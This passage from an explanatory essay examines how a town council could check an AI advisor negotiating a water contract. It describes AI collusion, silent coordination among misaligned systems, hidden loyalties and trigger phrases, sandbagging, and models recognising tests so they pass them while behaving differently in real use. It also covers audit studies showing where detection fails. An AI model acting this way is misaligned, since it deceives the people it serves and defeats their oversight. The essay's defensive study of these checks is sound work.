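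Drexler envisions a large arrangement of specialised systems in which some propose plans, others compete to find fault with them, and people decide. A system trying to deceive its users would need every critic to stay silent, including critics with different training and a reason to expose it. Drexler concludes that several systems, none of them trustworthy alone, can together give answers that people can rely on.

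He lists six conditions that help collusion and six opposite conditions that disrupt it. The last column applies them to one advisor negotiating with the operator's AI.

| Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion | The water negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Many actors | Two |
| Partial collusion is enough | One defector ruins it | Either agent can ruin it by refusing |
| Similar actors | Different histories and opposed aims | Opposed instructions, but perhaps the same base model |
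| Free communication | Narrow channels | Long talks about every clause |
| Repeated decisions, with actions in view | Single decisions, with little in view | Many rounds, and each agent sees the other's offers |
| Shared knowledge of these conditions | No such knowledge | Each agent probably knows most of them |

Most of the conditions in the table favour collusion, and the council did nothing unusual to create them. Two agents cannot negotiate a long contract without talking at length and responding to each other's moves. The second row is the main exception. Collusion requires the advisor's cooperation, so a firmly loyal advisor is enough to prevent it. But if the advisor is willing to collude, nobody else has to keep quiet.

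The same two AI products might negotiate contracts in hundreds of towns, which could give the advisor a reason to cooperate with the operator's AI instead of exposing it. Suppose the advisor could gain 10 units of whatever it values by exposing the operator's AI, or 3 units from each contract on which the two cooperate. With only one contract, the advisor would gain more from exposure. But if the contracts continue and the advisor gives each one a fraction δ of the weight of the one before, lasting cooperation is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 10 when δ exceeds 0.7. The advisor could then make a concession in one town in return for a concession in another, and neither council would see the exchange.

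The council can change several of these conditions. It can add critics from other developers that read the drafts and the transcript but never exchange messages with the operator's AI. It can use a fresh copy of the advisor for each group of clauses, so that no copy has a long history with the other side. It can also restrict the agents to structured offers, with a figure for the threshold and a number of days for returning the pumps, but the advisor could then not ask why the operator wants a clause. Adding critics is probably the best of these options, because it turns two actors into several without making the negotiation harder, and collusion fails if even one critic reports it.

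### Coordination without communication

Separating the critics from the operator's AI would not help if very capable systems could coordinate without communicating. The essay *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* sets out the reasoning for systems that are far more intelligent than people and do not share human goals.

The essay argues that AI systems' conclusions converge as they reason better, because there are many ways to be wrong but only one truth to find. Each system can therefore predict what the others will decide by examining how it makes its own decisions. Each also sees that all of them would do better by working together against people than by betraying each other. If a system decides to cooperate, it can infer that the others have reached the same decision for the same reasons. The systems then act as if they had made a deal, without sending any messages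 that people could intercept. The essay compares them to two suspects who know each other so well that they invent the same alibi in separate rooms. People can't take part, it argues, because they can't model the systems well enough to make credible promises to them.

Drexler replies that systems clever enough to work out that others like themselves exist would also work out that different ones exist. They would expect to face critics with different knowledge and opposed tasks, and would see that deception was likely to fail. He claims only that some arrangements of AI systems can prevent collusion, so an example of a badly designed arrangement does not refute him.

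The disagreement is about whether capable systems stay different from one another. The errors of leading models already overlap more than those of weaker ones, which is slight evidence for convergence. But making the same errors is very different from secretly reaching the same decision to betray users. The argument for silent coordination also depends on every system involved having goals opposed to people's. A loyal advisor that could predict the operator's AI well enough to coordinate with it silently would use that ability to get the town a better deal.

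Even if Drexler is right, his argument doesn't apply to a town that sends one advisor to negotiate alone, because a disloyal advisor would have no critics to fear. *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* also makes a simpler point, which doesn't require superhuman intelligence. Powerful rivals often combine against a weaker party because they talk to each other more than to the weaker party. In the essay's example, a member of a small tribe tries to play two colonising nations off against each other. The nations hate each other, but they meet constantly, and between his visits they agree on terms that leave him out. Something similar happened to Lobengula when a rival syndicate merged with Rhodes's group.

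The advisor and the operator's AI could settle 50 clauses between two council meetings, and reopening any one of them might then require changes to the others. This could happen without collusion, because the two agents had more opportunities than the council to adjust the deal. The council could require the advisor to stop after every few clauses and bring back the open choices, including those the two agents had found easy to agree on.

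## How an advisor's loyalty could be checked

A council that can't judge the water contract seems no better able to judge its advisor. It could hire an inspector to examine the advisor, but then it would have to judge the inspector. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra described an extreme version of this problem in 2021. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. She has no résumés or references, so she has to rely on an interview or work trial she designs herself. The applicants all have a reason to make a good impression, whether they sincerely want to help her, want to keep her happy for now, or plan to take the money.

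One proposal is to have people verify a simple advisor, which then verifies a more capable one, continuing the chain up to an advisor that no person could assess. But if each verdict has a 95% chance of being right, a chain of ten has only about a 60% chance of containing no mistake. The real odds could be worse, because a disloyal advisor that is approved early can approve other disloyal ones. The whole chain also depends on the first check, which a person makes without help.

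A check like that can stop the regress. The child can't judge a business plan, but she can hide a false invoice in the accounts and see which applicants report it. If one applicant accuses another of inventing a warehouse, she can visit the address. The town's part-time lawyer can read one clause, compare two dates or call another town. At least one check on the advisor has to end in a step this simple, because otherwise the council has to take someone's word for everything.

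### Planted clauses

The lawyer could add a harmful clause to an old contract and ask the advisor to report on the contract. Because she added the clause herself, she can check whether the report mentions it without anyone's help.

An advisor that misses a trap may be unskilled rather than disloyal. To find out which, the lawyer can submit every contract twice, once under the operator's name and once under the name of a company that has no dealings with the advisor's maker. An unskilled advisor should miss about as many traps in each set. Suppose the advisor misses ten traps under the operator's name that it finds under the other company's, and none the other way around. If the name made no difference, the chance of all ten misses falling under the operator's name would be about 1 in 1,000.

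Suppose the advisor finds every trap in n independent tests. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1% and 300 tests, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and a higher failure rate would make a perfect score even less likely. A perfect score on 300 tests therefore gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%. For n tests, the 95% upper limit is roughly 3/n.

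| Number of tests | Highest likely failure rate after no failures | After one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |

These limits are weaker than they sound. They do not mean that the advisor has a 95% chance of being loyal. If 3,000 towns used an advisor with a 1% failure rate, and each town's contract contained one trap, the advisor would miss about 30 of the traps. The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, but 300 rewordings of the pump clause are closer to one test than to 300.

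The limits also apply only to cases like those tested. Shulman warned on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a model can behave normally until it receives a stimulus that would never occur by chance, and then turn against its user. If a trigger phrase appeared in one contract in 10,000, a random sample of 300 would have only a 3% chance of including it. If the operator knew the phrase, it could put the phrase in an important contract.

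A laboratory would have to write the 300 traps. It would also have to keep them secret and replace them regularly, because a maker that obtained them could train its advisor to find only those traps.

### Checking the advisor's report

Planted clauses show how the advisor handles contracts the town won't sign. Other checks apply to the advisor's report on the real contract.

The council could pay a second advisor for every harmful clause that the first one left out or played down. The lawyer would have to confirm each finding herself, since the first advisor would otherwise be judging its own omissions. The second advisor should therefore give her a page number and one sentence about what the clause allows the operator to do.

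If the council only offered a reward, the critic's maker would do best by having it object to everything. The council could prevent this by charging for objections that the lawyer rejects. If a confirmed fault earns $900 and a rejected objection costs $100, an objection pays on average when it has more than a 10% chance of being right. A $900 charge would raise that threshold to 50%, which would save the lawyer a lot of reading but deter some correct objections that had seemed unlikely.

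This check can catch a trap the first advisor noticed and kept quiet about. It misses errors the two advisors share and anything they have agreed to hide. If the critic reports nothing, the council can't tell whether there was nothing to find. To test the critic, the lawyer can delete some of the first advisor's warnings before passing on the report. If she deletes ten and the critic restores eight, the critic probably catches most omissions of that sort.

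Lobengula's practice of having a second person translate a document back would also work for a summary. A different model would receive only the advisor's summary and write out the contract terms it implies. Suppose the summary says that the operator may run the pumps during a shortage. The rebuilt clause might give the operator control when the council declares a shortage, while the real one does so when the operator's own index passes the threshold. The lawyer could see the difference by reading two short paragraphs.

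Back-translation catches vague wording and missing conditions, but an accurate summary will pass even if nobody understands what the clause would do in a dry year. It can also miss a gap in the summary, because a model that has read thousands of water contracts may fill the gap with the usual wording and happen to match the original. Any summary leaves out a lot, so comparing all 400 pages would produce hundreds of harmless differences. The council should save this check for the 20 or so clauses with the most at stake.

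An outside party may know things that are not in the contract. Menelik learned from other governments that his treaty had two meanings, but only after he had signed it. The council could ask three towns that already have contracts with the operator how often it has taken over their pumps. It could also ask a hydrologist how the index behaves in a drought, and a councillor could understand both answers.

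Outsiders can be mistaken or have their own interests. A town that regrets its contract may exaggerate, while one that hopes to renew on good terms may say as little as possible. Asking also takes time and may reveal the council's worries to the operator. Other towns may be bound by confidentiality clauses that forbid them to answer. The council should call them before it signs such a clause itself.

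### Advisors built by rivals

Shulman suggests that people who can't assess an advisor should check whether rival factions' advisors agree. Each faction would train its own advisor, or have people it trusts audit one, and the factions would then compare the answers. He compares this to scientists of different religions agreeing about when the dinosaurs lived. Someone who can't follow the geology can still see that people with very different beliefs reached the same date. He imagines Grok telling American conservatives true things they did not expect to hear, and ChatGPT doing the same for progressives.

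Suppose the majority party on the council wants the contract and the opposition wants to keep the pumps in public hands. Each party could choose an advisor and give it the same written questions, such as how often the index would have passed the threshold in the last 20 years. If both advisors answer 11, a resident who trusts neither party has good reason to believe it, because the majority would have preferred a lower number. If one answers 11 and the other 2, the council doesn't know which is right, but it knows which calculation should be redone.

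Comparing rival advisors can expose a bias towards one faction, but it works badly where the factions want the same thing. For example, both factions might want the 200 jobs the operator has promised, and neither can ask the people who will live in the town in year 14. The comparison also misses errors that the advisors share, which are more likely if both factions rent the same base model.

Truth-washing is a risk here too, since a party could order a biased advisor and call it honest. Shulman thinks independent watchdogs could help by testing the big companies' models for honesty and bias. They would have far fewer resources than the companies, but he thinks their independence is an enormous advantage. A local party could hardly build or audit its own advisor, so an association of towns or a national party would probably have to do that for a town.

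Rivals could instead inspect a single advisor together, much as election supervisors in the United States include representatives of both parties. But Shulman notes that Russian or Chinese experts searching Windows for back doors could stop buying the software if they found one, yet could not be sure of finding them all. He thinks the same may be true of AI models. He wants governments to pay for research into finding hidden triggers or making them harmless, for instance through extra training that limits how a model can react to one.

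### Advisors that recognise a test

Planted clauses are useful only if the advisor treats the real contract as it treated the tests. A disloyal advisor that could tell a test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, might report all the lawyer's traps and say nothing about the operator's. A loyal advisor may also have this ability, but it has no reason to behave differently because of it.

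Evaluation awareness can make a perfect score very weak evidence of loyalty. Suppose 10% of advisors are disloyal, loyal advisors always pass, and a disloyal advisor passes only if it recognises the test. If 5% of disloyal advisors recognise it, a pass lowers the probability that an advisor is disloyal from 10% to about 0.6%. If 80% recognise it, a pass lowers that probability only to about 8%.

Current models recognise tests fairly well when asked to. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of chats and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. A model's score is roughly the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing would score 50%. Scores ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6. In all three families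 of closed models, the newest model did best. OpenAI's models rose from 78% to 83% and Google's from 76% to 87%.

Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice by itself, if it answers honestly. Counting how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning gives a lower limit, because a model can notice a test without writing that down. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of one set of trials. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share rose from 20% to 80% during training. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports roughly 9% for the later Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment evaluation. The evaluations differed, so the lower figure doesn't show that newer models notice less.

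Even training meant to make a model safer can make it more aware of its situation, including whether it is being tested. According to *The Evaluation Differential*, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained a model not to scheme. The model then showed less covert behaviour but more of this awareness, so part of the improvement may have come from recognising the tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. According to OpenAI's fuller account, o3 and later models reasoned more about grading and oversight over the course of some training meant to improve their capabilities.

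The lawyer can make her tests harder to recognise by using real material. During the negotiation, she could plant a clause in her own copy of the operator's latest draft and ask a separate copy of the advisor to review it. She would have to make sure the clause never reached the version the council signs.

Even realistic material may not prevent a model from recognising a test. On two sets of practical tasks, GPT-5.4 almost always judged that the purpose was to get useful work done, but when Li and colleagues asked where the same tasks came from, it usually identified them as tests. They recommend that evaluators report how recognisable a test is alongside its results. A council should ask for that figure before it relies on a laboratory's verdict.

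### Looking inside the advisor

A laboratory can also audit the advisor for hidden objectives, using methods beyond ordinary questions. Researchers test these audits by training a model to have a hidden objective and seeing whether other people can find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and others trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it and to hide that it did so. Four teams with different kinds of access investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that methods that read the model's internal activity could recover the objective, but asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

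Later experiments have been less encouraging. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and taught them not to confess. One behaviour was slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An auditing agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour after each investigation. When the agent could only chat with the models, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations.

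The best additional tool raised the auditing agent's success rate to 58%. It used another model to write many fragments of text for the audited model to continue. Tools that read a model's internal activity helped with some models, but none did as well overall as the best tools that used only the model's output. When one tool adjusted the models' internal activity to make them more honest, the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. The models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on them.

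One of the hidden behaviours resembles that of an advisor that goes easy on a particular operator. The models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary questions, but it did much better with a tool that had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The models wrote messages in which the user claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 investigations of one model and 14 of 16 of another. A laboratory could use the same tool on the town's advisor and check whether it writes messages from users who say they work for the operator.

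Auditors are more likely to detect a secret loyalty when they know whom to suspect. Lamerton and Roger trained models to secretly serve one politician and otherwise behave normally. Auditors who could examine only the models' output found nothing unless they knew which politician to ask about, and even then they usually missed the loyalty. A council can name the most likely suspects, such as the operator and the advisor's maker, and the laboratory could compare how the advisor treats them with how it treats unrelated companies. If the advisor served somebody the council had not thought of, the audit would probably miss the loyalty.

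A disloyal advisor could also pretend that it can't understand a difficult clause, so that its disloyalty looks like incompetence. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could detect models that conceal their abilities. The auditors received five models, two of which underperformed on purpose in some tests. After 160 hours of work, they had classified only one of the five correctly. They missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three of the others, partly because those had odd but harmless habits that their trainers had added to confuse the auditors. When the auditors could also train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

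The same study found that training on a single correct example of a task restored full performance in every model that had been holding back. Nobody has to identify those models first. The training sometimes improved the other models too, so improvement is poor evidence that a model was holding back. A laboratory with permission to train the town's advisor could train it on a few worked examples of contract review, whatever the audit had found. Taylor and colleagues caution that their method may work less well on models that hide their abilities for their own reasons.

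Auditors can examine training records as well as the finished model. Lamerton and Roger had more success screening training examples than questioning models, though only on very small samples. With complete records, a laboratory could also repeat the training and see whether it produced the same model.

Shulman thinks such records would help but would not be enough, because people have slipped vulnerabilities into software whose code anyone could read. More detailed records do give a dishonest maker more chances to make a revealing mistake, but experiments on subliminal learning suggest that data can pass on a trait without looking suspicious. The maker may refuse to reveal its data for commercial reasons, and a town could not afford to repeat the training. Realistically, the town could at most ask for an independent laboratory to inspect the records in confidence.

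The simplest check is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If the advisor writes that it will leave out the pump clause because its maker would prefer that, the lawyer can understand the problem without technical training. Reasoning that looks innocent is much weaker evidence, because models don't always write down what influences them. Models that don't reason before answering mention being in a test less than 1% of the time, but Li and colleagues point out that they don't obviously behave as though they were unaware of it. The auditors in the sandbagging experiment couldn't have relied on written reasoning either. The trainers had built the underperformance directly into the models, so the models didn't need to work out a plan.

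### When loyalty stays unproven

Most towns will probably still have some doubt about their advisor after these checks, so they will have to limit the damage it could do. A good record on small purchases, such as stationery, is not a strong reason to lift the limits, because an advisor that secretly served the water operator would have no reason to cheat the town on them.

The first limit is to let the advisor recommend terms but never agree to them. This slows the negotiation. If the council meets every two weeks and can settle five disputed clauses at each meeting, 50 clauses will take 20 weeks. The operator may withdraw its offer in that time, and tired councillors may start to approve whatever the advisor recommends. The council could leave itself fewer points to review by letting the advisor settle minor ones that are easy to reverse, such as the layout of the monthly bill.

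The council can also refuse any clause that no councillor can explain. To test this, a councillor should describe, without the advisor's help, what the clause would have done in a particular past year, and the lawyer should check the description against the text. Like refusing clauses that the advisor can't certify, this will sometimes lose the town a good offer. To estimate the cost of refusing a clause, the council can ask for a price with it and a price without it. If the operator quotes $4.8 million a year with the pump clause and $4.9 million without it, the town would be paying $100,000 a year to avoid a risk it does not understand. The operator may exaggerate the difference, especially if nobody else is bidding. But councillors can judge whether avoiding the risk is worth $100,000 a year even if they don't understand the formula.

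Shorter contracts would limit how long a mistake could last, but they would cost the town more each year. Suppose the operator has to spend $10 million on new pipes. Ignoring interest, it could recover this at $500,000 a year over 20 years, but would need $2 million a year over five. The town could avoid the increase by promising to buy the pipes at their remaining value if it left, but it would owe $7.5 million if it left after five years. With five-year contracts, the town would also have to negotiate four times in 20 years instead of once, and check its advisor again each time.

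A right to cancel is of little use if nobody else can run the pumps. To be able to cancel, the town would need its own engineers, its own copies of the maintenance records and control software, and another supplier willing to take over at short notice. Two engineers at $100,000 a year each would cost $4 million over the life of the contract, and in most years the town would seem to get nothing for the money. The council would also have to be willing to cancel on a suspicion it could not prove, so it would sometimes give up a good contract.
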